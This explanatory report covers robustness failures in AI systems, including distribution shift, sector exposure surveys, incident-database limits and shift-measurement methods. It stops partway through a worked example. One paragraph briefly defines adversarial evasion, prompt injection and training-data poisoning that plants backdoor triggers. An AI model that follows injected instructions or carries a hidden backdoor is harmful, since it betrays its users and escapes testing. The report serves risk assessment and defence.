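# Which uses of AI are prone to robustness failures, and how exposure is judged

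## What robustness failures and exposure are

Developers train most modern AI systems by fitting a statistical model to a large set of examples, then test them on examples they held back. A good test score is stronger evidence of how a system will perform on similar data than on different data. A system in use may receive plenty of different data, because the new setting differs from the old one or because somebody has tampered with the inputs. A *robustness failure* is a harmful or unacceptable loss of performance caused by unfamiliar, degraded or manipulated inputs. Some deployments receive such inputs every day and others hardly ever, so a buyer or regulator can judge a good deal about the danger before the system is deployed.

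A typical robustness failure involved a system for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease in people with diabetes. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) reports that the model did as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a clinical field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs of patients' eyes because the lighting was poor.

### Robustness of what, and to what

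*Robustness* is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change in a specified way. The changes must be specified because no system maintains its performance under all circumstances, and no tester could check whether one did. One international standard on neural networks nevertheless describes robustness in those terms. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on how to make the EU AI Act's robustness duty testable, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask more narrowly which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes.

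Which measure of performance a system should maintain under disturbance depends on its job. A filter that picks out videos safe for children should keep its precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shoplifting detector should keep its recall, the share of real cases it finds, because a shop may accept false alarms as long as the detector catches most thieves. A disturbance could leave overall accuracy unchanged and still ruin either system by replacing tolerable errors with serious ones.

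On the second question, Freiesleben and Grote add that one has to state how large a change the system must withstand and how much loss is acceptable. A tool that supports clinical decisions can tolerate far less loss than one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to auditing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, where a robustness claim names the system, the behaviour, the condition and the criterion for passing. An example would be the claim that a particular image classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy under random pixel noise of a given strength, though passing that test would not show how well the classifier handles fog or blur.

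The relevant changes also vary with the technology. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. For these, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes faults in the tools (a service that times out), harmless changes to the environment (a new date format) and rewordings of the same request ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription").

*Operating conditions* are the stated range of places, users, equipment, inputs and tasks for which a system is supposed to work. Engineers, especially in automated driving, call this range the operational design domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that operating conditions are part of any claim about an AI system's performance. For example, if a car has a good record on dry motorways, its maker needs new evidence before making any claim about how it drives in snow.

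### Three ways for data to shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. P(X, Y) is then the probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer, and a shift has occurred when P(X, Y) in deployment is not the P(X, Y) of training. This joint probability comes apart in two ways:

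P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y) is how common each answer is. P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is once the input is known, and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is once the answer is known. The kinds of shift differ in which of these probabilities change.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the makers of an app that names garden plants collected all their training photographs in June. In November, users send it photographs of bare stems and wet brown leaves. The correct name for each plant has not changed, but the app was trained on few pictures like these.

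In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose an app guesses from a fever whether a caller has flu, and 80% of people with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of people without it. In a winter week when 30% of callers have flu, about 77% of callers with a fever have flu. In summer, when 3% of callers have flu, the figure is about 20%. An app that still answered "flu" to every fever would then be wrong for about four in five callers with a fever, even though the fever rates among people with and without flu haven't changed.

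*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and correct answer, even if the inputs look the same. Suppose a route planner predicts journey times from the hour and the two addresses. The city closes a bridge, and the same trip at the same hour now takes forty minutes instead of twenty. (In the flu example, the new base rate also changed P(Y|X), but "concept shift" usually refers to changes that go beyond a new base rate.) This kind of shift is the hardest to detect because familiar-looking inputs don't guarantee familiar conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Someone who monitored only the planner's inputs would not notice the change.

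Real deployments rarely involve only one kind of shift. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) traces shifts to changes in population, policy and how people take measurements, any of which can change several terms at once. The paper also raises a harder problem for chatbots. One can always write down a P(X) over everything a user might type, but future conversations need not follow it, because what people type depends on the interface, their own choices and the model's earlier replies. For such systems, the notation is more a way to think about shift than something to estimate.

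### Accident and attack

Sensor noise, image compression, weather and the passing of time all change a system's inputs without anyone intending harm, while other changes are deliberate. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, distinguish between these non-adversarial and adversarial conditions and note that distribution shift can occur in both. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, likewise treats attacks as synthetic distribution shifts.

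Failures on naturally occurring inputs and failures under attack are formally similar, but they differ greatly in how they affect exposure. In ordinary use, difficult inputs turn up at a rate that doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for an input that breaks the system and then sends it repeatedly. A weakness that ordinary use would trigger once in a million cases can therefore account for most of what an attacker submits.

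Attackers mainly target a model's inputs or its training data. *Evasion* means altering the input to a model that is already in use. Freiesleben and Grote mention a coloured patch that disabled part of a self-driving car's vision system when it was in the camera's view. *Prompt injection* is a version of evasion for language models, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Poisoning* happens earlier and means tampering with the training data. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, which *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes as a trigger that an attacker implants during training to make the model misbehave under certain conditions. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because their data do not contain the trigger. Evasion requires access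 to the system's inputs and poisoning requires access to its training data, so a company that is protected against evasion can still be very exposed to poisoning if it trains on text from the public web.

### Use case, data and model

Nobody can test an AI system against every conceivable change. Self-driving cars need protection from attacks, but an epidemiologist's model for forecasting the spread of a virus may not. Tamponi and colleagues name three contextual drivers that determine which changes matter for a given system.

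The *use case* covers the field, the task within it and the environment where the system will run. For software that reads CT scans, the use case includes the scanner model, the patient's size, the radiation dose and any other illnesses the patient has.

The amount, quality and type of the *data* affect how prone a system is to robustness failures. A large and varied training set covers more of the situations the system may meet, while errors and gaps reduce that coverage. The likely disturbances depend on the type of data. Images are subject to noise, blur and weather, and text to typing errors, substituted words and changes of style.

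The *model* matters because designs react differently to the same disturbance. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network, tends to raise accuracy, but it also makes some models easier to attack.

### Two medical classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies to show how much these drivers change the work. Both studies apply convolutional neural networks, an established design for image recognition, to medical images. Both measure performance by AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

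In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort kidney cancers on slides into three subtypes, though Tamponi and colleagues list the task as detection. The network was trained on 897 patients from a public research collection and tested on 249 patients from Aachen. This is *external validation*, a test on data from a site, period or population that played no part in building the system. The network did very well, with an AUROC of 0.960.

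They then attacked it, mainly with a method that finds the small change to each pixel that would most increase the network's error, makes those changes, and repeats the process while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. They ran this attack at three strengths. Human observers began to notice the noise only at more than a hundred times the strongest of these. They also tried two remedies, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches) and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

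| AUROC, kidney cancer subtypes | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Convolutional network, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |

The network that worked without trouble at a new hospital did worse than guessing when invisible noise was added to its input. Both results are about robustness, but neither could have been predicted from the other. Transformers' advantage may not be general. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one fixed noise pattern to degrade seven newer pathology models from a family that mostly uses transformers, though their attack strengths are not directly comparable.

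In *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. With no attacker involved, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on held-back Shenzhen images to 0.71 on 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.71 is real, but no one can say how much of it came from moving from Chinese to American patients and how much from other differences between the datasets. The subtitle of the 2020 journal version by Sathitratanacheewin, Sunanta and Pongpirul blames "dataset distribution shift", but the American set had no tuberculosis labels. A positive Shenzhen image showed a case of tuberculosis, while an American image counted as "abnormal" if the radiologist's report mentioned any of fourteen chest conditions, including hernias and slightly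 enlarged hearts. Image format and disease severity probably differed as well. The 0.85 is also imprecise, because it was measured on a tenth of the 662 Shenzhen images, or about 66.

Many developers did not attempt even a flawed test on outside data. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites a review by Harris and colleagues in which 80% of the published work on software for detecting tuberculosis from chest X-rays either reused the training databases for testing or did not comment on the test data.

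The same studies help distinguish robustness from accuracy. A wrong answer on an ordinary, familiar input is an accuracy problem, not a robustness failure. When the tuberculosis network misread a typical, clean Shenzhen X-ray, it was simply not accurate enough, and shift isn't needed to explain the error. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' second network, for subtypes of stomach cancer, scored only 0.782 before any attack, which is an accuracy problem. Its drop to 0.000 under the strong attack was a robustness failure. Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness presupposes good performance under training conditions and concerns what happens beyond them.

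### Exposure, sensitivity and severity

The kidney experiment shows how badly a network performs under attack, but it can't be used to estimate how often anyone will attack a pathology laboratory.

*Baseline exposure* is how often, and how strongly, a deployment will meet conditions that can cause robustness failures, judged before protective measures are counted. It includes natural shift and *adversarial pressure*, the degree to which people have the motive, access and feedback to make the system fail on purpose. *Sensitivity* is how much performance falls, or harm follows, when such a condition occurs. All three networks in the table above faced the same kind of attack at the same strengths, but the strongest attack reduced one network's AUROC by more than half and another's by about 0.02. *Severity* is how grave the resulting harm is. An app that sorts photographs meets strange lighting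 constantly and may misfile many pictures without hurting anyone. A system that reads a gauge in a chemical plant could go years without an odd input, and then a single misreading could kill someone.

Of Tamponi and colleagues' three drivers, the use case has the most influence on exposure and severity, while the choice of model mainly affects sensitivity. Training data have some effect on each of these quantities because they determine which inputs count as unfamiliar.

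High exposure therefore does not mean that a system will fail. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) describes a system that was trained on X-rays from nine countries and did not fail when tested on an independent set of patients from India. It caught 88% of the tuberculosis cases, compared with an average of 75% for radiologists based in India, and correctly cleared 79% of the people without the disease, compared with 84% for the radiologists. This result can be compared only loosely with that of the Shenzhen network, because the two studies differ in much besides the variety of their training data.

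One reason to judge exposure before safeguards is that an organisation uses the exposure to decide how much protection it needs, so a rating that already assumed the protection would be circular. Safeguards also tend to be narrow. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the coming attack, which a defender seldom has. Safeguards can also lapse. A hospital that has a second doctor check every result may drop the check when money is short, even though the scanners, the patients and any attackers haven't changed. Jiang and colleagues similarly assess a model's own reliability before considering external safeguards, though they assess the model and not the place where it is used.

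## What expert surveys and incident records say about sectors

The sector is a sensible first guide to a system's baseline exposure. A buyer who knows only that a system will run in a bank or a hospital can already guess roughly how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would gain by fooling the system. Researchers have compared sectors by surveying experts and collecting incident reports. Neither method measures robustness directly, and both have significant gaps when used to judge it.

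### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The team recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these specialists, 214 finished all three.

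The questions covered 24 risks and 14 sectors. The risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The sectors came from the North American Industry Classification System, a government scheme for sorting businesses by what they do. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They rated only risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varied widely by risk. For example, 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 127 in "lack of capability or robustness" and 163 in lack of transparency.

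On average across all the risks, the experts rated information (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave health care a high median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Accommodation and food services, arts and entertainment, and a broad group that includes agriculture and manufacturing ranked near the bottom, with median ratings of 2 to 3. The experts agreed most about the top and bottom of the ranking. Saeri and colleagues attribute the greater disagreement about the middle to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect those industries.

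*A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Thompson, who co-wrote the study, lists all fourteen sectors, apparently from most to least vulnerable. Trade, transport and utilities come tenth, just below management and administration. That would be a surprisingly low rank for a sector that includes driverless lorries and the electricity grid if the list showed where AI is likely to fail, but it is less surprising given what the experts were rating.

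### Vulnerable in what sense

Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity, but they use both words differently from the earlier sections of this report. Their "exposure" is the extent to which an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. Their "sensitivity" is how much the organisation would suffer if the risk came true, which is closer to severity. Neither term covers the conditions that a particular system meets. A bank that runs everything on AI, using only clean and stable records, would have high exposure in the study's sense but low baseline exposure. The reverse would be true of a farm with a single weeding robot that works in mud and low sun.

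Differences in how much AI each sector uses probably explain a good part of the ranking. Saeri and colleagues describe the low-rated sectors as ones with lower AI use, so a low rating may mean only that a sector doesn't use much AI yet. If so, the rating doesn't show that a manufacturer about to install AI faces little risk.

The overall ranking also mixes robustness with 23 other risks, several of which, such as unemployment and the concentration of power, have little to do with whether a system copes with unfamiliar inputs. Ratings for robustness alone would be more useful, but the study shows them only as shading in a heat map, and its text neither gives the figures nor compares the sectors on them. The text does say that finance is highly vulnerable to "AI system safety failures", but that phrase resembles the heading for a group of six risks, which includes misaligned goals, dangerous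 capabilities and the welfare of AI systems as well as robustness. Neither the text nor the overall ranking therefore supports a ranking of sectors by robustness.

Even clear robustness ratings would need careful reading. The experts used a definition covering systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", but the risk's label pairs robustness with lack of capability. A chatbot that is always bad at arithmetic would therefore count alongside one that fails when users change their phrasing. Attacks on AI systems and unequal performance across groups are separate risks in the list. The latter would include a medical tool that fails on patients who were rare in its training data. A full picture of robustness failures would have to combine at least three of the 24 risks.

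The experts' written comments are just as scattered. One notes that insurers' risk models can quickly lose accuracy when natural disasters become more frequent and severe. This is a clear example of concept shift, since the same house in the same place now carries a different risk, but the study's supplement lists it under environmental harm.

The panel's makeup and the survey's design are reasons for caution about the ratings, even for what they cover. The panel knew a lot about AI risk, but over two thirds of its members worked at universities or other research organisations, and they may know less about how a warehouse or a clinic runs from day to day. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Agreement among members is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the final ratings are not 272 independent judgements. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague,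 but everyone saw the other ratings between rounds, and the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical and that better evidence could in principle settle it.

### What the incident records count

Records of past failures are the obvious place to look for such evidence. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incident Monitor. Researchers at MIT maintain a third, the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label each report in the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes these labels and a small test of their reliability.

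The tracker classifies each incident by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, risk domain, subdomain (the same 24 risks as in the Delphi study) and cause, but not by industry sector. Someone who wanted to know whether hospitals have more robustness failures than banks would have to go back to the reports and sort them by sector.

The causal label also does not distinguish a camera blinded by fog from an ordinary software bug, because it records only the stage of the AI life cycle from which the harm arose and whether anybody intended it. The closest label for robustness failures is "lack of capability or robustness", which has the same ambiguities as before.

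By the tracker's count, the share of reported incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while reports of deepfakes and fraud grew. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that AI systems became more robust.

One reason for caution is that the tracker assigns exactly one subdomain to each incident. If a thief uses a deepfake to get past a bank's face check, the incident is both fraud and a robustness failure, but it can be recorded as only one of them. As deepfakes spread, more of these incidents may be recorded as fraud, which would lower the robustness share even if no system had improved.

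It is also unclear how accurate the labels are. To find out, the MIT team had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classify ten incidents separately and then settle their differences. The team compared the agreed labels with those of eight language models. Before their discussion, the reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU risk level.

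On the subdomain label, the one that matters for robustness, the stronger models scored just below the level of agreement between the two humans. But with only ten incidents, one changed label moves the score by ten percentage points. The models also varied in how often they gave the same answer when they classified an incident three times. Averaged over the five kinds of label, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%.

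A labelling model can get a category's share of incidents nearly right while mislabelling many individual incidents. Suppose that 10% of all incidents are truly failures of capability or robustness, and that the model misses 30% of these and wrongly adds 5% of the others. Its labels would give a share of 11.5%, made up of 7 points of real cases and 4.5 points of mistaken ones, so about two in five of the incidents under the label wouldn't belong there. These error rates are invented, because a test on ten incidents is far too small to estimate the real ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger test and intends to relabel the full database with an updated model and instructions, which could change the shares for past years too.

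### Why a falling share need not mean fewer failures

Even if every label were correct, robustness failures could become more common while their share of incidents fell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database added 100 incidents in 2021, of which 40 were robustness failures, and 500 in 2025, of which 100 were. The share would fall from 40% to 20%, but the number of reported robustness failures would rise from 40 to 100. Deepfakes and scams can lower the share this way by adding to the total. In most of them the AI did what the scammer wanted, so they are evidence about misuse and have very little bearing on robustness.

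The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of failures. Thompson notes that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, and lists moving beyond voluntary disclosures and media reports as an open problem. Journalists prefer stories that are new and easy to see. A faked video of a politician is public as soon as someone posts it, but a company that loses money because its stock-ordering system over-orders after a change of supplier has no reason to tell the press. Interest also fades, so a chatbot error that made headlines in 2021 might not have been reported in 2025.

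Even the people who run a system don't notice some of its failures. When a screening tool misses a tumour, it returns the same "nothing found" result as for a healthy patient. The error may never be discovered, or only years later, when few people would think to blame the software. Such errors are a particular problem for robustness because a system often gives no sign that an input was unlike anything in its training data.

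Then there is the missing denominator. Incident databases count failures but not uses, and nobody keeps a reliable count of how often each sector uses AI. For robustness failures, the number of reported incidents is roughly a product of four quantities:

reported incidents = uses × P(difficult condition) × P(failure | difficult condition) × P(report | failure)

The second term on the right is the "how often" part of baseline exposure. The third reflects sensitivity and any safeguards in place. A database supplies only the number on the left, and very different combinations on the right can produce the same number. The table uses invented figures to show how this could mislead someone comparing two sectors.

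| Invented figures for one year | Banks | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions | 2 billion | 5 million |
| Share of decisions made under difficult conditions | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of those decisions that fail | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share of failures that reach the press | 10% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 10 |
| Failures per million decisions | 1 | 100 |

Banks have twenty times as many reported incidents as farms, but farm systems fail at a hundred times the rate. The whole difference in failure rates comes from exposure, because both kinds of system fail in 0.1% of difficult cases but farm systems meet difficult conditions a hundred times as often. A regulator who looked only at the incident database would send inspectors to the banks, where systems fail less often.

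Knowing the number of decisions would help only partly. Reported incidents per million decisions are 0.1 for banks and 2 for farms. These rates put the sectors in the right order, but they show a twentyfold gap when the true gap is a hundredfold, because a smaller share of farm failures reaches the press. If the difference in reporting were larger, the order could also be wrong.

It is unclear what to count as one use of AI. A driving system makes many decisions every second, while a mortgage model makes one per applicant, so a comparison per decision would make the driving system look misleadingly reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cites aviation, health care and nuclear power as fields where incident reporting has made people safer. Airlines know how many flights they operate and for how many hours, but AI has no equivalent unit that works across sectors.

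Even if every incident were reported and every use counted, the number of incidents would still depend on safeguards as well as baseline exposure. A payment system that criminals attack all day may have a clean record because its owner spends heavily on defence. Another firm could lose a lot of money if it concluded from that record that it didn't need the same defences.

Incident reports are still worth reading individually. A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen, even if there are no other reports of it. A bank that plans to identify customers by voice can look for reports of fraud involving cloned voices and try the same methods on its own system. For that purpose, one detailed report about the same use is more useful than the total number of incidents in the finance sector.

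### Two uses in one hospital

Even if someone could calculate a correct failure rate for each sector, it would be an average over systems with little in common. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, told MIT's business school that leaders in the most vulnerable sectors should understand that their exposure is not generic, because each sector has its own characteristics. The same argument applies within a sector, since the study's category of trade, transport and utilities includes both a delivery robot on an icy pavement and software that checks invoices in a warehouse office.

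Similar uses also appear in different sectors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi study, observes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions. A hotel chain that lets guests check in with a selfie and a photograph of their passport has installed much the same system as an online bank, and a criminal can try a forged passport on either. Being at the bottom of the sector ranking does not protect the hotel. It may attract fewer attacks because there is less to steal, but someone has to check that for this particular use.

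One expert in the Delphi study, commenting on robustness, said that the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to work, is mainly responsible for matching the system to a use case. The expert added that developers should tell deployers much more clearly what their models can and can't handle. A deployer can match systems to use cases only if it looks at one use at a time.

A hospital might buy two AI systems, one to prepare bills and one to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The billing system assigns payment codes to treatments using records that come in fairly fixed formats. The codes change, but usually on dates the hospital knows in advance, so it can retest the system before each change. People have a financial motive to manipulate the results, since a slightly different description of a treatment may bring in a higher payment. When the system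 gets a bill wrong, the insurer or the patient has a reason to complain, and the hospital can usually correct the error.

The sepsis system reads pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. These can change without notice, for example when a ward starts admitting older patients, the laboratory replaces a machine, or doctors order blood tests earlier. Hardly anyone has a motive to fool the system, but a missed warning can kill a patient, and staff may never learn that the system should have warned them.

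The billing system therefore mainly needs protection against manipulation, while the sepsis system mainly needs protection against unannounced shifts in its data. A failure of the sepsis system could also do far more harm. A hospital that gave both systems a single "health care" rating would probably protect the sepsis system too little and give the billing system the wrong kind of protection.

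## Measuring how far deployment data differ from training data

The sector gives only a first guess at exposure. An organisation with a particular use in mind can get a better estimate by collecting data from where the system will run, comparing them with the training data and checking the system's answers on them. Starting with the steps that take the least work makes sense, because their results show where the more laborious ones are needed.

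A hypothetical meal-kit company has a model that predicts whether a customer will cancel within three months. It trained the model on customers in its home country and now wants to use it abroad.

### What to write down and what to collect

The company first states the model's operating conditions, which might be "adult customers in the home country, on an annual, monthly or trial subscription, scored on the first of each month from their account records". A statement this specific already shows that the new use falls outside those conditions.

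The next step is to list what could differ. The new site has different prices and delivery times. Customers there may order in a different way, such as by phone instead of through an app, which leaves fewer clicks to analyse. They may also be younger. Season matters if the training data came from the summer and the launch is in January, when many people sign up and soon lose interest. A policy, such as a law on cancelling subscriptions, can change what customers do. Someone may also change the upstream software, which prepares the data before the model receives them.

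Changes in how data are recorded or extracted are easy to overlook because the people the data describe may not have changed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Part of the fall came from a column counting each patient's emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After the team corrected the column, changes in the patient mix no longer caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in any large subgroup.

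*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising, each person gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's ability to repay has changed.

Deployment data can also lack a column that the training data had. *TabFSBench* (2025) is a benchmark for feature shifts, which are changes in the input columns a model receives. On one dataset about eye movements, the average accuracy of 24 models fell from 54% to 50% when the degree of shift reached 11%. LightGBM, a widely used method, fell much further, from 59% to 47%.

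The company then collects a deployment sample, which it should draw at random from live records after they have passed through the same software that will feed the model. A hand-cleaned extract would hide faults that arise before the data reach the model. The company can collect the sample safely by running the model in the background for a few weeks without acting on its predictions.

A company with no customers abroad yet can still check its model with a time-ordered split, training on its older records and testing on the newest. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) credits this recommendation to the developers of the TabReD benchmark, who argue that all tabular data are tied to a time. A random split mixes old and new records, so it can't show how a year's delay affects the model. The time-ordered split measures only the effect of changes over time,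 not the effect of moving to another country.

### Comparing the inputs

The *population stability index*, or PSI, is a common way to compare old and new inputs, especially in banking. The analyst sorts the records into groups and calculates each group's share of the training data, p, and of the deployment sample, q. Then:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

The sum runs over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each group whose share has changed adds a positive amount, because q − p and ln(q/p) have the same sign, and a group whose share hasn't changed adds zero.

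For the meal-kit company, the groups are the three kinds of subscription. The company can calculate the accuracies in the table only later, once it has labels, which are records of who canceled.

| Subscription | Share at home | Share abroad | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy at home | Accuracy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 50% | 30% | 0.10 | 95% | 95% |
| Monthly | 30% | 30% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
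| Trial | 20% | 40% | 0.14 | 70% | 60% |
| All customers | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | 88.5% | 79.5% |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The company's 0.24 therefore counts as a small change, even though the share of trial customers has doubled. These cut-offs are conventions that nobody derived from a model's loss of accuracy, and du Pisanie and colleagues say that such rules are hard to justify statistically.

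The cut-offs don't account for sample size or the number of groups. Suppose an analyst sorts 100 new records into ten groups that each held a tenth of the old data, and nothing has changed. By a standard approximation, chance alone will push the PSI above 0.1 about one time in three. With 10,000 records this would almost never happen. To find a suitable cut-off, an analyst can draw thousands of random samples from the old shares, each the same size as the new one, calculate the PSI of each, and use the value that only 5% exceed.

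With very large samples, tests of this kind have the opposite problem and detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, but no bank would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which is the sum across groups of the smaller of the two shares. For the meal-kit company the overlap is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80%, which is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.24.

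The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is present in one dataset and absent from the other. The analyst must then merge groups or replace the zero share with a small made-up one, and the result depends on that choice.

The most important assumption behind the PSI is that the groups capture the differences that matter. Analysts usually calculate it for one column at a time, so they can miss a change in how columns are related. Suppose that at home most annual customers are over 50 and most trial customers are under 30, while abroad most annual customers are under 30 and most trial customers are over 50. The age shares and the subscription shares could each be the same in both countries, so both PSIs would be zero, even though combinations of age and subscription that were rare in the training data would be common abroad.

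A *classifier-based shift test* can find changes like this. The analyst labels every training record "old" and every deployment record "new", trains a second model to tell them apart, and tests it on records not used to train it. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. In the meal-kit example, a classifier given only the subscription type could reach at most 60% accuracy, by predicting "new" for trial customers, "old" for annual ones and either for the rest.

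A score near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier was powerful enough for the data and had enough records to learn from. A high score may reflect a trivial difference. For example, if the company leaves the currency in the records, the classifier will separate the two countries perfectly without learning anything about customers. The analyst therefore has to check which columns the classifier relied on and decide whether they could affect the model's answers.

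### Estimating performance without labels

The company will not know for three months which of its new customers cancel. In the meantime, it can try to estimate the model's accuracy from the inputs alone. One way is to use the classifier that distinguishes old records from new ones to give more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, and then recalculate the model's accuracy on the old records, whose outcomes are known. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists this as a common method for covariate shift.

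With equal numbers of old and new records, the weight is π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that a record is new. Two thirds of the trial records in such a pool are new, so each old trial record gets a weight of 2. Monthly records get a weight of 1 and annual records 0.6. The estimate is then:

(0.5 × 0.6 × 95) + (0.3 × 1 × 90) + (0.2 × 2 × 70) = 83.5%

The true accuracy is 79.5%. The estimate accounts for the new mix of customers but not for the fall in accuracy among trial customers, because the method assumes that P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs, is the same in the training and deployment data. Unlabelled data cannot show that this assumption is false, however much is collected.

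It also assumes that the old data contain some records of every kind found in the new data. If customers abroad can pay with a supermarket voucher and nobody at home ever has, there are no old voucher records to weight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly notes that concept shift has no clear definition for inputs that occur in only one of the two datasets, and proposes a modified measure that analysts can estimate from limited samples.

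Under label shift, P(X|Y) is assumed to have stayed the same. In the flu app example from the first section, 80% of callers with flu and 10% of other callers have a fever. If r is the share of callers with flu, the share with a fever is 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r). When 12.1% of summer callers have a fever, solving for r gives 3%, without testing anyone for flu. But if another virus gave 20% of the callers without flu a fever, 21.8% of all callers would have one, and the same calculation would give 17% instead of the true 3%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states the general rule that something must stay unchanged between the labelled and unlabelled data, because otherwise there is nothing to learn from.

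Other methods use the model's outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes methods based on the model's confidence, on agreement between predictions, and on changes in how often the model gives each answer. The simplest estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels, its average confidence should match its accuracy. But the meal-kit model would still report about 70% confidence for trial customers abroad, because they look the same as trial customers at home, so the estimate would again be about 83.5%.

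The paper criticizes these methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, which may be biased in the conditions that matter. It adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This should help when the second model has information about the new setting that the first lacks, but it can't help much if both learned from the same outdated facts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods of this kind.

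### Splitting a drop into its causes

Nothing fully replaces labelled data from the new setting. External validation of this kind is best known from hospitals, but any organisation that can find out the right answers can do it. Suppose the meal-kit company follows 400 randomly chosen customers abroad for three months and finds an accuracy of 79.5%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the drop from 88.5% is real. The 60% estimate for trial customers is much less certain, with a range of about 52% to 68%, because the sample includes only about 160 of them.

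The company now knows that it has lost 9 points but not why. Let a be a group's accuracy at home and b its accuracy abroad. The drop splits into two sums:

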